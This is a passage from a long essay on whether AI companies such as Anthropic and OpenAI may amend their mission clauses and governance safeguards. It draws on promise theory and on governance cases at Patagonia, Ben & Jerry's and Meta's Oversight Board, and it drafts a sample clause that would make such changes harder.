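The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it only concerns release. A company may still have a good enough reason to break a promise, and a duty can end without a release. If A promises to guard B's house for a month and B sells it halfway through, A's duty to guard it ends. Similarly, if Anthropic stopped working on AI altogether, its promise to develop AI responsibly would lapse.

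The second premise may have exceptions. Pruss (2015), in *Promises without release*, imagines promising an employee to fire them if they are inexcusably late once more to a meeting with upper management. If the employee could cancel the promise after being late again, it would have been pointless, so Pruss explores the idea that some promisees cannot grant a release. The words may be better described as a threat, or as a promise to the other people at the meeting. But even if Pruss is right, the example doesn't help a company that wants to amend its mission, because promises are harder to escape when the promisee cannot release them.

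A more serious difficulty is that humanity has no way to release anyone. It cannot vote as a body, and many of the people covered by the words "long-term benefit" in Anthropic's clause have not been born. If only humanity could release a lab from its promise, the promise might last forever, whatever people later learned about AI, which is a good reason to take the objections seriously.

### Whether the companies promised anything

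A defender of the companies could say that a mission only states an aim, so there is no promise to be released from. In *On Promises*, a chapter of his 1625 treatise on the law of war and peace, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius distinguished three kinds of statement about what a person will do. A bare assertion does not bind the speaker. An engagement binds him but gives nobody else a right to demand performance, while a promise gives another person that right. If the missions are engagements, the companies have a duty to pursue them, but nobody holds a right that could be waived. An amendment would then need a good reason rather than a promisee's permission.

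Contract law has a test for telling a promise from a statement of intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law* notes that the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American law that courts often follow, defines a contract in section 1 as a promise, or set of promises, that the law enforces or recognizes as a duty. Under section 2, a speaker makes a promise by showing an intention to act in a specified way, if the other party is justified in understanding this as a commitment, whatever the speaker privately had in mind.

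Parts of OpenAI's Charter pass this test. OpenAI used the word "commit" when it undertook to stop competing with a safer project, and it described a typical condition that would trigger that undertaking. Anthropic's mission clause reads more like an aim, and Mowshowitz thinks the company's prospectus was meant to claim a big mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. But Anthropic has used stronger language elsewhere. Its outside lawyers, Morley and colleagues, wrote in 2023 that it wanted a legal structure that could "commit the company to safety and responsibility", and on the cover of its prospectus Anthropic refers to "our commitment" to both. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company wrote that trustees would have enough independence to balance the public's interests with those of stockholders. A reader could fairly conclude that Anthropic had committed itself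 to giving the public's interests real weight, though not to any particular decision.

The vagueness of both missions counts against calling them promises. According to Verkerke's *Collaborative Teaching Materials for Contracts*, a promise may be too indefinite to enforce because the parties never meant to bind themselves or because a court can't tell what they agreed. Most judges would struggle to say what "the long-term benefit of humanity" requires in a particular case. But a vague promise can still rule some things out. If a company's own tests showed that a model would probably help someone carry out a massacre, and the company released it anyway for the revenue, it couldn't defend the release by saying that "benefit" is vague.

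Some philosophers focus less on a promise's wording than on its effect on the people who hear it. In Scanlon's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, A owes B something if A deliberately leads B to expect it, knows that B wants that assurance, and intends to give it, and if both are aware of all this. Judith Jarvis Thomson holds that a promise invites the other person to rely on it, which means making plans around it as well as believing it.

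Some people meet these conditions much better than humanity as a whole does. A researcher who turned down a better-paid job because of Anthropic's mission has planned around it, and so has a donor who supported OpenAI because it was a charity, but most people have never read either mission. On these theories, the company owes its promise only to the people who heard the assurance and perhaps relied on it, a smaller group than its words suggest. Each of them can waive only their own claim, so a stockholder vote would still not release the company.

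Scanlon's approach has trouble with a case he calls the Profligate Pal, a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody believes the next one. If the duty comes from raising expectations, the friend seems to owe nothing, which is hard to accept. The same problem arises if other companies have made the public cynical about corporate missions, because that cynicism shouldn't reduce what a company owes people.

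Philosophers also disagree about whether humanity can accept a promise. Margaret Gilbert thinks that a promise is a joint commitment, which requires each party to express readiness to the other. Humanity has never done so and probably never could. Stephen Darwall compares a promise to a gift, which the recipient must accept or at least not reject. A promise to the public meets this condition more easily, since there has been no general refusal, although people who do not yet exist have had no chance to refuse.

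John Rawls's account relies less on what each person heard. He held that people must do their part in an institution if it is just and they have voluntarily accepted its benefits. Promising is such an institution, and someone who uses its language to win trust and then ignores its rule free-rides on everyone who keeps their word. OpenAI collected tax-exempt donations for its stated purpose. Anthropic's gains are harder to measure, but it described its mission and the Trust on the cover of the document it used to sell shares to the public. It would be unfair for either company to benefit from the trust that comes with a commitment and then call the commitment a mere aim once it becomes burdensome.

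The objection is therefore stronger against the mission sentences alone than against those sentences read with the companies' surrounding statements. OpenAI's commitment looks more like a promise because it was more specific and came with charitable donations. Anthropic's is closer to the border between a promise and what Grotius called an engagement. Still, it is reasonable to hold both companies to at least a loose promise to give humanity's interests real weight.

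### Whether the promise included the power to amend it

A better reply for the companies is that their amendment clauses could be exceptions within the promise, like A's "unless my partners call me back". But it is hard to say when an exception is so broad that it leaves nothing of the promise.

Contract lawyers call a promise illusory if its words leave performance entirely up to the speaker. According to the official comments on section 2 of the Restatement, such words are not a promise. Under section 77, a speaker who reserves a choice between alternatives has given enough to support a bargain if each alternative would have been enough by itself. The same is true if one would have been enough and there is a substantial possibility that events will remove the inadequate ones before the speaker chooses.

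The American contracts scholar Samuel Williston made a similar distinction in *Sec 43 Offers And Agreements Where The Promisor Retains An Option*. He wrote that a promise is illusory only if the promisor's option is unlimited. For example, a seller can make a valid promise to convey ten acres out of a particular eighty, provided the ten are of average value and quality. But when a promisor may choose between performances and delivers none, a court bases the damages on the least valuable one.

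One way to read an amendment clause is to look for the least the company could do without breaking its terms. If A promises B that every evening A will either sleep at the house or telephone the alarm company, B can count only on the telephone calls. Similarly, if a company's managers can reduce its mission to nothing whenever they like, the public has no commitment to rely on. A reserved power threatens the promise less if people outside management must agree to its use.

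Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy comes closest to being an illusory promise, because the company's board can rewrite it after consulting the trustees. The mission clause is harder to change because, under Delaware's default rules, the founders need the support of at least one director elected by the Trust. That promise is real as long as the trustees and the directors they elect are independent.

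The override of the Trust is harder to judge. Before Anthropic went public, outside investors held many of the votes, so management could not have used the override alone. If the founders and employees can now overrule the Trust together, as Mowshowitz believes, it would give the public little protection against the founders unless the employees were willing to oppose them.

A notice period can also keep a promise from being illusory. American courts usually accept a right to cancel on thirty days' notice, because the promisor is still bound for those thirty days. OpenAI's agreement to give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to certain changes works in a similar way, but a promise that is firm for only three weeks at a time gives little long-term assurance.

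An exception also has to be part of what the company told people. Under Section 2 of the Restatement, a promise depends on what the promisee was justified in understanding, and nobody can take account of a term the company did not disclose.

| What the company disclosed | Example | Effect on the promise |
|---|---|---|
| The full term | OpenAI's 2025 clause on competitors | An exception for people who relied on the policy afterward |
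| That a term existed, but not its details | Anthropic's override by "a supermajority" in 2023 | An exception only in the sense an ordinary reader would give it |
| Nothing | Any exception found only in an unpublished agreement | No exception |

In 2023 an ordinary reader would have understood Anthropic's override as a way to correct mistakes. The reader would have expected it to require a large vote of stockholders and to become harder to use over time. If the trust agreement set an easier test, or if Anthropic has since made the override easier to use, the company cannot fairly claim that the public accepted those easier terms. Courts often apply a similar rule to contracts, interpreting an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it.

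Outsiders may not be able to tell which row of the table applies to an agreement they haven't read. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor at Loyola Law School who studies nonprofits, raised the same problem about OpenAI in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). She said it was "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little.

Anyone who reads a mission clause should know that stockholders and directors can amend it, because Delaware's law is public and has always let a corporation change its purposes. The companies could make this point in reply, but they would be confusing a legal power with permission to use it, which Hohfeld separated. B knows that A's partners can make A come back to work, and Y knows that X can sell the land to Z, but neither has agreed that doing so would be all right. To turn a legal power into an exception, the company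 has to say that its commitment is subject to that power. Anthropic came close to saying this about the Trust when it presented the override as part of the design, but it gave no such warning about its mission clause.

### Whether the people with the votes act for humanity

Trustees or founders might claim to release the company on humanity's behalf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes four views of representation distinguished by the political theorist Hanna Pitkin. Descriptive representatives resemble the people they represent. Symbolic representatives stand for them, as a monarch may stand for a country, and substantive representatives act in their interests. Formalistic representation concerns the institutional arrangements for how someone becomes a representative (authorization) and how the people represented can respond to what the representative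 does (accountability).

Whether a release is valid depends mainly on whether the person giving it was authorized to do so. Suppose a neighbor who is fond of B tells A that the street is safe and A should go home. The neighbor means well and may be right, but can't release A from a promise to B because B never gave the neighbor that authority. Being accountable to B afterward would give the neighbor a reason to be careful, but not the authority to release A.

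| Who | Did the public authorize them? | Can the public hold them to account? | Reason to expect good motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trustees | No. The company chose the first ones, and trustees choose their successors | No | They have no financial stake |
| California's attorney general | Partly. California's voters did | Yes, in California | The office has a legal duty to protect charitable assets |
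| Anthropic's founders | No | No | They built the safeguards and have pledged most of their equity |
| Employees | No | No | Many joined because of the mission |
| Investors | No | No | Some may care about safety, and a catastrophe would hurt their returns |

The best case for the trustees comes from the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke, as Pitkin describes him in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Burke thought that political representatives represent objective interests, which he believed could exist apart from anyone's opinions. On this view, a few wise people could represent humanity's interest in safe AI without being elected. Pitkin uses Burke to show how the idea of representation changes when representatives stand for "unattached abstractions" instead of people.

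Even if Burke is right, his argument supports letting trustees judge what is good for humanity, not letting them give up what humanity is owed. Someone who understands B's interests perfectly still can't release A from a promise to B.

Fried and Reiter call such guardians "agents without principals" because nobody outside their own group can direct them. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* describes a similar problem among unelected representatives who create the constituency they claim to speak for. Prior authorization and later accountability don't constrain them as they would an elected politician. The remaining check on the trustees is their own character, and Kevin Frazier, who runs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the Trust was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing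 the first trustees could help preserve the mission but also raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body, so even its claim to represent humanity's interests in substance is open to dispute.

Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected OpenAI's current board himself. Aprill said of the Foundation directors who also sit on the for-profit company's board that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." In September 2026, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust, to the Foundation's board. He attends the for-profit company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Previously, Zico Kolter was the only Foundation director without a vote on that board. Christiano's appointment makes the Foundation's board more independent of the business but gives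 it no more authority from the public.

An elected attorney general has the strongest claim to act for the public. Voters in California and Delaware elect theirs and can vote them out. But the two states have about 40 million residents between them, roughly half of one percent of the people OpenAI's mission is meant to benefit. Fried and Reiter also doubt that the attorneys general will always have the will, means or political influence to protect the public. And neither office claimed to release OpenAI from anything when it reviewed the restructuring. Each declined to object, which is closer to a third party choosing not to enforce a promise than to a release by the person to whom it was made.

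The founders, employees and investors have no public authority. Anthropic describes its founders as stewards of the mission, which is a claim about their ability and motives. Many employees may care deeply about safety, but those with stock also gain when the company does well. Fried and Reiter list placating employees who are paid in equity among the pressures that could lead guardians to put profit first. Investors act for themselves or for the people whose money they manage. Any of these groups might make a better decision than an elected official would, but they lack the authority to release the lab from its promise.

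### Whether flexibility is good for humanity

The final objection is that even if nobody can speak for humanity, humanity is better off when the companies can change course. A rigid mission could force a company to do something harmful that its founders never imagined. Trustees can also be foolish or mistaken, which is why Anthropic wanted a failsafe.

OpenAI's experience in 2023 gives this argument some support. According to Fried and Reiter, the directors who dismissed Altman acted at least partly because they thought the mission required it, yet the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety later left to start potential competitors. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Some of those researchers might have left anyway, but the case shows that people loyal to a mission can set it back.

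Foundations and trusts have controlled other large companies for decades, but this is little evidence that a strict mission would work at an AI company without much flexibility. Fried and Reiter consider two examples. A trust that supports a school controls The Hershey Company, and a foundation that funds medical research controls the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk. The trust and the foundation depend on their companies' profits to do their charitable work, so mission and profit rarely conflict. At an AI company, the mission may require giving up a profitable product.

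The argument for flexibility is strongest for changes to the means. If the trustees prove incompetent, or a safety test turns out to measure the wrong thing, humanity gains nothing from keeping either. The company could reasonably presume that humanity would agree to the change, just as A would presume B's consent to leave the house and fetch the fire brigade. Doctors rely on similar reasoning when they operate on an unconscious patient.

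Presumed consent has limits. The surgeon does only what the emergency requires and tells the patient afterward. Similarly, presumed consent might cover replacing a trustee who is the problem, but it would not cover abolishing the Trust. It is also less convincing when the person presuming it stands to gain. A may sincerely believe that B would want A to go back to work, but B would be right to be suspicious if A's partners were paying A a bonus to do so.

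The argument for flexibility is that change serves humanity, so it cannot justify an amendment that stops the company from serving humanity. An amendment could clarify the company's purpose, for instance by saying that "humanity" includes future generations. That would help the promisee without taking anything away from it.

The line between means and ends isn't always clear. A company that puts humanity first has a different end from one that weighs humanity against its stockholders, even if both state their mission in the same words, so how strongly the mission counts against profit is more than a detail of procedure. A safeguard can also be part of what a company promised. If A told B that an independent guard would check the house every night, A owes B the checks as well as a safe house.

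### Three changes

None of the changes below would release the company from its promise, because nobody with the authority to act for humanity would have agreed to them. They differ in how much of the original duty the company could still carry out and in whether it had warned people beforehand.

| Change | What it amounts to | What the company still owes |
|---|---|---|
| It replaces the Trust with something as strong, by the procedure it disclosed | A permitted variation | Notice and an explanation |
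| It removes the Trust's power and puts nothing in its place | Loss of a safeguard, and perhaps a breach | The whole mission, and a new check on itself |
| It clarifies its mission clause | A permitted variation | The same mission, and an explanation |
| It removes humanity from its mission clause | A breach | The original mission, and repair |
| It moves the mission from a nonprofit to a PBC and keeps the mission's priority over profit | A permitted variation, if any safeguards it loses are replaced | The same mission with the same priority |
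| It makes the same move but weakens that priority | Partly a breach and partly loss of a safeguard | The original priority, and repair |

#### Removing the Trust's power

The Trust exists mainly to keep Anthropic to its mission. Without it, the company could still follow its mission clause, but the public would have less reason to expect that it would. Anthropic warned people in 2023 that stockholders could override the trustees, so a large stockholder vote to correct a real mistake would fall within that exception.

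An override by the founders and employees would be harder to defend. Anthropic had said that stockholders could check the trustees, and people who relied on this would have expected the founders to need the agreement of outside investors. If the company has since given the power to override to insiders, it has widened the exception after making the promise. Using that power could breach what Anthropic said about the Trust, even if it kept every word of the mission. Anthropic would owe the public an explanation of what the trustees had done wrong and who would now check the founders.

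#### Rewording a mission clause

Whether rewording a mission weakens the lab's promise depends on the new wording. When Anthropic changed its mission to humanity's long-term benefit, it arguably promised more than it had under the 2021 wording. OpenAI may have changed little when it removed "safely" from its tax return, since Fried told Gioino that the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety and that the deletion was "not that consequential".

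An amendment that replaced humanity with customers would instead resemble a letter from A to B announcing that A will leave on Friday. Contract lawyers call this repudiation, and it can allow B to treat the contract as broken before Friday. Humanity has no court in which to do that, but the moral position is similar. The company would still have its duty after announcing that it no longer accepts it.

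A promise still binds after it has been broken once. If A promises to guard B's house for a month but leaves for a night, and a burglar breaks a window, A owes B an apology and perhaps the price of the glass, and still has to guard the house for the rest of the month. A company that had removed humanity from its certificate should therefore go on serving humanity while it worked to restore the old wording. It could not compensate everyone in the world, but it could undo decisions it had made under the new clause. Explaining itself to the public would not be enough, because it would still owe them the mission.

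#### Moving a mission from a nonprofit to a PBC

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring replaced capped stakes with ordinary shares, which was mostly a change in how the lab pursues its mission. The restructuring also ended the mission's general priority over profit, and that changed the lab's purpose even though the mission statement remained.

Whether weakening the mission's priority was a breach depends on what OpenAI had promised. The duty to humanity in OpenAI's Charter and the company's warnings to investors are fairly strong evidence that it had promised to put the mission first, so the change looks like a partial breach. The nonprofit also lost its rights to profits above the caps and to govern AGI, but these rights are better described as safeguards, unless OpenAI had promised to keep them.

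Fried told Gioino that OpenAI's structure was about the best the company could have done "given the constraints", because it began as a nonprofit and later needed a lot of money. Necessity excuses only what the company had to do, and OpenAI never offered investors ordinary shares that kept the mission's full priority.

The conditions the attorneys general negotiated repaired some of the damage, and OpenAI could repair more without another restructuring. Outside safety decisions, its directors no longer have a legal duty to put the mission first. But Fried and Reiter point out that the law sets no minimum weight for profit when a PBC's directors balance it against other interests. OpenAI's directors can therefore still keep the older promise by giving the mission more weight than profit, for example when they decide which AI laws to lobby for.

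## Ways to write an amendment clause, and what each costs

The wording of an amendment clause affects who can end the commitment in practice, how fast they can act and who finds out, although the clause can't authorize a release on humanity's behalf. A drafter has six main options and can combine them.

| Option | Who gains power | What it prevents | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No amendment at all | The people who wrote the text, and the judges who interpret it | An open vote to weaken the mission | People work around a text they can't change |
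| A higher supermajority | Anyone with a blocking share | A bare majority acting alone | A few large holders agree, or new stock changes the count |
| Consent of an independent body | Its members, and whoever appoints or pays them | The owners acting alone | The owners replace the members, cut their funding or win them over |
| Consent of a public authority | The current officeholder | A private deal among insiders | A new official has other priorities, or the old one loses interest |
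| Public notice with a delay | Anyone who can use the time, such as employees, journalists and litigants | A secret or sudden change | Nobody with the power to stop the change objects |
| Freedom to change means but not ends | Whoever decides which is which | Open abandonment of the purpose | A change of ends passes as a change of means |

A ban on all amendments is hard to achieve because Delaware lets a corporation change its purposes, so the drafter would have to put the ban in a trust or a contract. The parties to a contract can usually agree to end it. A supermajority requirement is easy to write, but its strength depends on who holds the votes, as with Anthropic's 75% and 85% thresholds. OpenAI's 21-day notice to California involves a public authority and adds a delay, but it doesn't require the state's consent. Three companies outside AI provide evidence about independent bodies and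 about the distinction between means and ends.

### Patagonia's voting stock

In September 2022 the family of Yvon Chouinard, founder of the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, gave up its shares. Fortune (2022) reported that all the voting stock, about 2% of the total, went to a new Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98%, worth about $3 billion, went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends Patagonia's spare profits on environmental causes.

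Patagonia says the voting stock gives the trust the right to approve the company's directors and any change to its charter, including its "reason for being". The Collective has almost all the economic interest but cannot vote on amendments. According to Fast Company Middle East, the trust can also remove the chief executive if the board fails to, and it can never sell its stock.

This is a strong form of independent consent because the trust has all the votes, so it does not depend on another owner to keep a promise, and no group of stockholders can override it. But family members and their closest advisers oversee the trust, and Fortune pointed out that the Chouinards had kept control of the company while giving away its profits. The veto protects Patagonia's mission much better from outsiders than from the family. An assessor would also need to know who can amend the trust agreement.

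### Ben & Jerry's and its owners' promise

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the merger agreement set up an unusual board of eleven. Unilever chose one director, the chief executive had a seat, seven seats went to independent directors, and two went to the nominees of an outside company. Co-founder Ben Cohen filed the agreement in court with his *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022).

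The independent directors nominated their own successors, and Unilever's subsidiary Conopco, the sole stockholder, had to elect them. Conopco could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors requested it in writing. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and could block marketing or products that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever controlled the finances and had final authority over the annual business plan.

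Unilever could amend these terms only if Ben & Jerry's agreed, through directors who had been on its board when it signed the agreement or through someone they designated. Ronald Soiefer, then a senior Unilever lawyer, thought the arrangement would last. "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock," he said, as quoted in the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

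The arrangement lasted two decades, until the dispute over sales in the West Bank. The board sued in 2022 and settled that December. It sued again in November 2024, claiming that Unilever had four times stopped the brand from calling for a ceasefire in Gaza and had threatened to dismantle the board, according to Fortune (2024). Unilever denies censoring the company.

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Within days Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's internal rules to limit directors to nine years of service, counting years they had already served. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that the limit ended the terms of three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. By late January six of the eight directors had left, and the remaining two had links to the parent company. The plaintiffs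 say Magnum also refused to seat a new independent director under rules it adopted after his appointment. ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026) reports that they also allege Magnum changed the bylaws so the board could meet without independent directors.

Nobody had amended the merger agreement. The plaintiffs argue that Magnum removed the directors and called it disqualification. Magnum says its changes are "wholly aligned with the merger agreement", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*.

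On August 21, 2026, a federal judge, P. Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (Inklebarger, 2026) quotes his finding that the board's powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's". The merger agreement named people who could enforce the rules on appointing and removing directors, but nobody who could enforce the board's authority over the social mission. But the judge let the directors challenge the new eligibility rules (*Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, Insurance Journal, 2026), so the court still has to decide whether an owner can use a bylaw to do what it had promised not to do.

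Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signaled that it would replace its charitable foundation (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). Cohen called the appointments improper, while a spokesperson said they gave the company the right governance under the merger agreement. The new directors have backgrounds in areas including civil rights and environmental justice (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). They may prove committed to the social mission, but the previous independent directors did not choose them.

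A few months before the purge, van den Hoek (2025) found in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* that control of board seats at Ben & Jerry's had been "surprisingly resilient" and had protected the company's mission far better than contractual commitments. The events of December 2025 weaken that contrast, because the seats also depended on a contract. Conopco owned the stock and had only promised to vote it as the independent directors wished. Patagonia's trust, like Anthropic's, holds the stock that elects directors, so an owner would find it harder to take the seats away by changing a bylaw.

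### Changing the purpose of Meta's Oversight Board trust

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta, then called Facebook, created a Delaware purpose trust in 2019 to fund the board and protect its independence. Under Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019), an amendment needed the agreement of three parties:

- the individual trustees, who supervise the board's administration
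- the corporate trustee, a trust company that holds the money
- Meta itself

The trustees could make only those changes they thought necessary or advisable "to carry out the Purpose of the Trust". In effect, they could change how the Trust pursued its purpose, but not the purpose itself.

In August 2023 the trustees used that power to replace the purpose. The Oversight Board's *Deed of Amendment* (2023) has signature blocks for all six individual trustees and for the consent of the other two parties. The original purpose was to support one board that dealt with Facebook and Instagram. The new purpose still includes supporting that board, but it also covers "one or more structures" for decisions about content on "one or more online platforms" and allows for bodies set up under future laws.

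The restriction did not stop the trustees from rewriting the purpose it referred to, because they also judged what that purpose required. The change looks harmless, and a broader purpose may well help the trust survive, but the same wording might have given little protection if all three parties had wanted a narrower one.

Three consents can also come from fewer than three independent parties. In Facebook's *Deed of Amendment* (2020), one trust company acts as both the corporate trustee and the initial individual trustee. Since the trustees restated the agreement in 2025, amendments have needed the corporate trustee's consent only if they add to its duties. Amendments therefore usually need consent only from the individual trustees and Meta, which appoints the trustees.

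Under the current trust agreement (Oversight Board, 2025), Meta can also tell a trustee to resign, without giving a reason, in the last six months of any term and the first twelve months of a renewed one. Renewed terms last three years, so Meta can dismiss the trustee this way for about half of each renewed term. Members of the Oversight Board vote on changes to its charter, but not on changes to the trust agreement.

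Meta cannot revoke the trust, but it has almost no duty under the agreement to add money. Paul and Wang (2025) report in *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* that Meta had promised at least $35 million a year through 2027. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that Meta then added $13 million to keep the Oversight Board running through 2028. The board got the extra money after publicly criticizing Meta's policies in 2025, which is some evidence that it can disagree with its funder, though it still depends on Meta choosing to pay again.

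### Limits of the comparison

None of these companies' missions is a promise to all of humanity. Patagonia says it is in business to save the planet, and the Oversight Board serves people who use Meta's platforms. Unilever made its promises to Ben & Jerry's, which could agree to change them and had lawyers to negotiate the terms. The cases are therefore useful evidence of who can release a company from a promise in practice, but not of who could validly release an AI company from a promise to everyone.

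A right to sue after a decision is also less useful at an AI company than at an ice cream company. A court can restore the ice cream company's directors, and the company can publish a statement a year late, but the release of a dangerous AI model may be impossible to undo. An AI company's safeguard therefore has to work before the decision to release.

### Strengthening a sample clause

Suppose an AI company has a trust that elects most of its board. The founders have 45% of the votes, one large investor has 25%, employees have 16% and the public has 14%. These figures are illustrative, as are the 85% threshold and the 180-day delay. The table builds up the clause one sentence at a time.

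| Sentence added to the clause | Who can still end the commitment |
|---|---|
| "Stockholders with 85% of all votes may change or end the Trust." | The founders, the investor and the employees, who have 86% together and can act in an afternoon without telling the public |
| "Before they vote, the company must publish the full proposal and the reasons for it." | The same three groups, in public |
| "The change takes effect 180 days after the vote, if stockholders then approve it again by the same majority. Until then the Trust keeps its powers and funding." | The same three groups, if they still agree six months later |
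| "The change also needs the written consent of the Review Panel." | The same three groups together with a majority of the panel, or with anyone who can replace the panel |

Publishing a proposed amendment leaves everyone's vote intact but makes a selfish vote more embarrassing. It has to be published before the first vote, because later notice gives people less chance to change the result.

The delay is effective mainly because a second vote follows it. Without that vote, the three groups could simply wait. They have only one percentage point more than they need, so the amendment fails if holders of more than one point change their minds, as employees might after six months of public argument. The Trust must also keep its powers during the delay, or the company could release a model that the trustees would have stopped.

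The panel adds protection only if the three groups cannot control it. If the founders choose its members, the last sentence adds little more than a signature. In a better version, several outside institutions would each choose one member for a fixed term, and the company would have to pay for the panel's work in advance. The panel would also have an explicit right to sue, which the Ben & Jerry's directors lacked when they tried to defend the social mission. Even then, the panel's consent would not release the company from its promise.

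There are still two ways around the clause. Stockholders with 85% of the votes might delete the later sentences first and then end the Trust under the original sentence. Or the company might leave the clause alone and adopt a term limit that disqualifies every trustee. The drafter needs to add one more sentence: "These steps also apply to changes to this clause, and to any other act that would have the same effect." A court would have to decide what counts as the same effect, but the company could no longer argue that the steps apply only to formal amendments.

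### The case against strong entrenchment

A clause that is hard to change preserves its drafters' mistakes. Under the sample clause, a company with incompetent trustees would have to keep them for at least six months, and indefinitely if the panel refused consent. The Ben & Jerry's agreement similarly gave the owner no way to remove a bad independent director if her colleagues supported her. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that Magnum accuses Mittal of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional". Mittal is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation and says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights.

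The agreement was also hard to amend by consent, because only directors from 2000 or their designee could approve an amendment on behalf of Ben & Jerry's, and fewer of them remain each year. An owner who can't get consent has more reason to look for another way to make the change, which outsiders may find harder to see. A drafter can reduce this risk by making it easier to replace a trustee than to change the mission. Someone independent would then have to decide which rule applied to a given change, since the Oversight Board's trustees treated a new purpose as a way of carrying out the old one.

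Investors may also stay away from a company whose mission they cannot change, or pay less for its shares. Patagonia's founder, Yvon Chouinard, avoided this problem by doing without them. In his 2022 letter he wrote that going public would have been a "disaster", because even well-meaning public companies face too much pressure for short-term gain. A profitable clothing company can forgo investors more easily than an AI company that needs tens of billions of dollars for computing power.

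But investors accept more restrictions than this objection suggests. Unilever agreed to the independent board in order to buy Ben & Jerry's, and the public bought Anthropic's shares knowing that the founders would control the general vote. These examples don't prove that investors would accept a veto by a truly independent panel, since Unilever kept control of the finances and Anthropic's founders own a lot of stock. Unilever's later conduct suggests that an investor may accept a restriction to get a deal and resist it once it becomes expensive.

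Finally, the independent body can be captured. The company may appoint its friends, as Meta's power over the trustees would allow, or make the members worry about their funding. If the body chooses its own successors, the company cannot appoint them, but the body can become a faction that answers to nobody. A captured panel is in one respect worse than no panel, because its approval makes a bad amendment look legitimate. Having several institutions appoint members makes capture harder, but may produce a panel that cannot agree on a change humanity needs.
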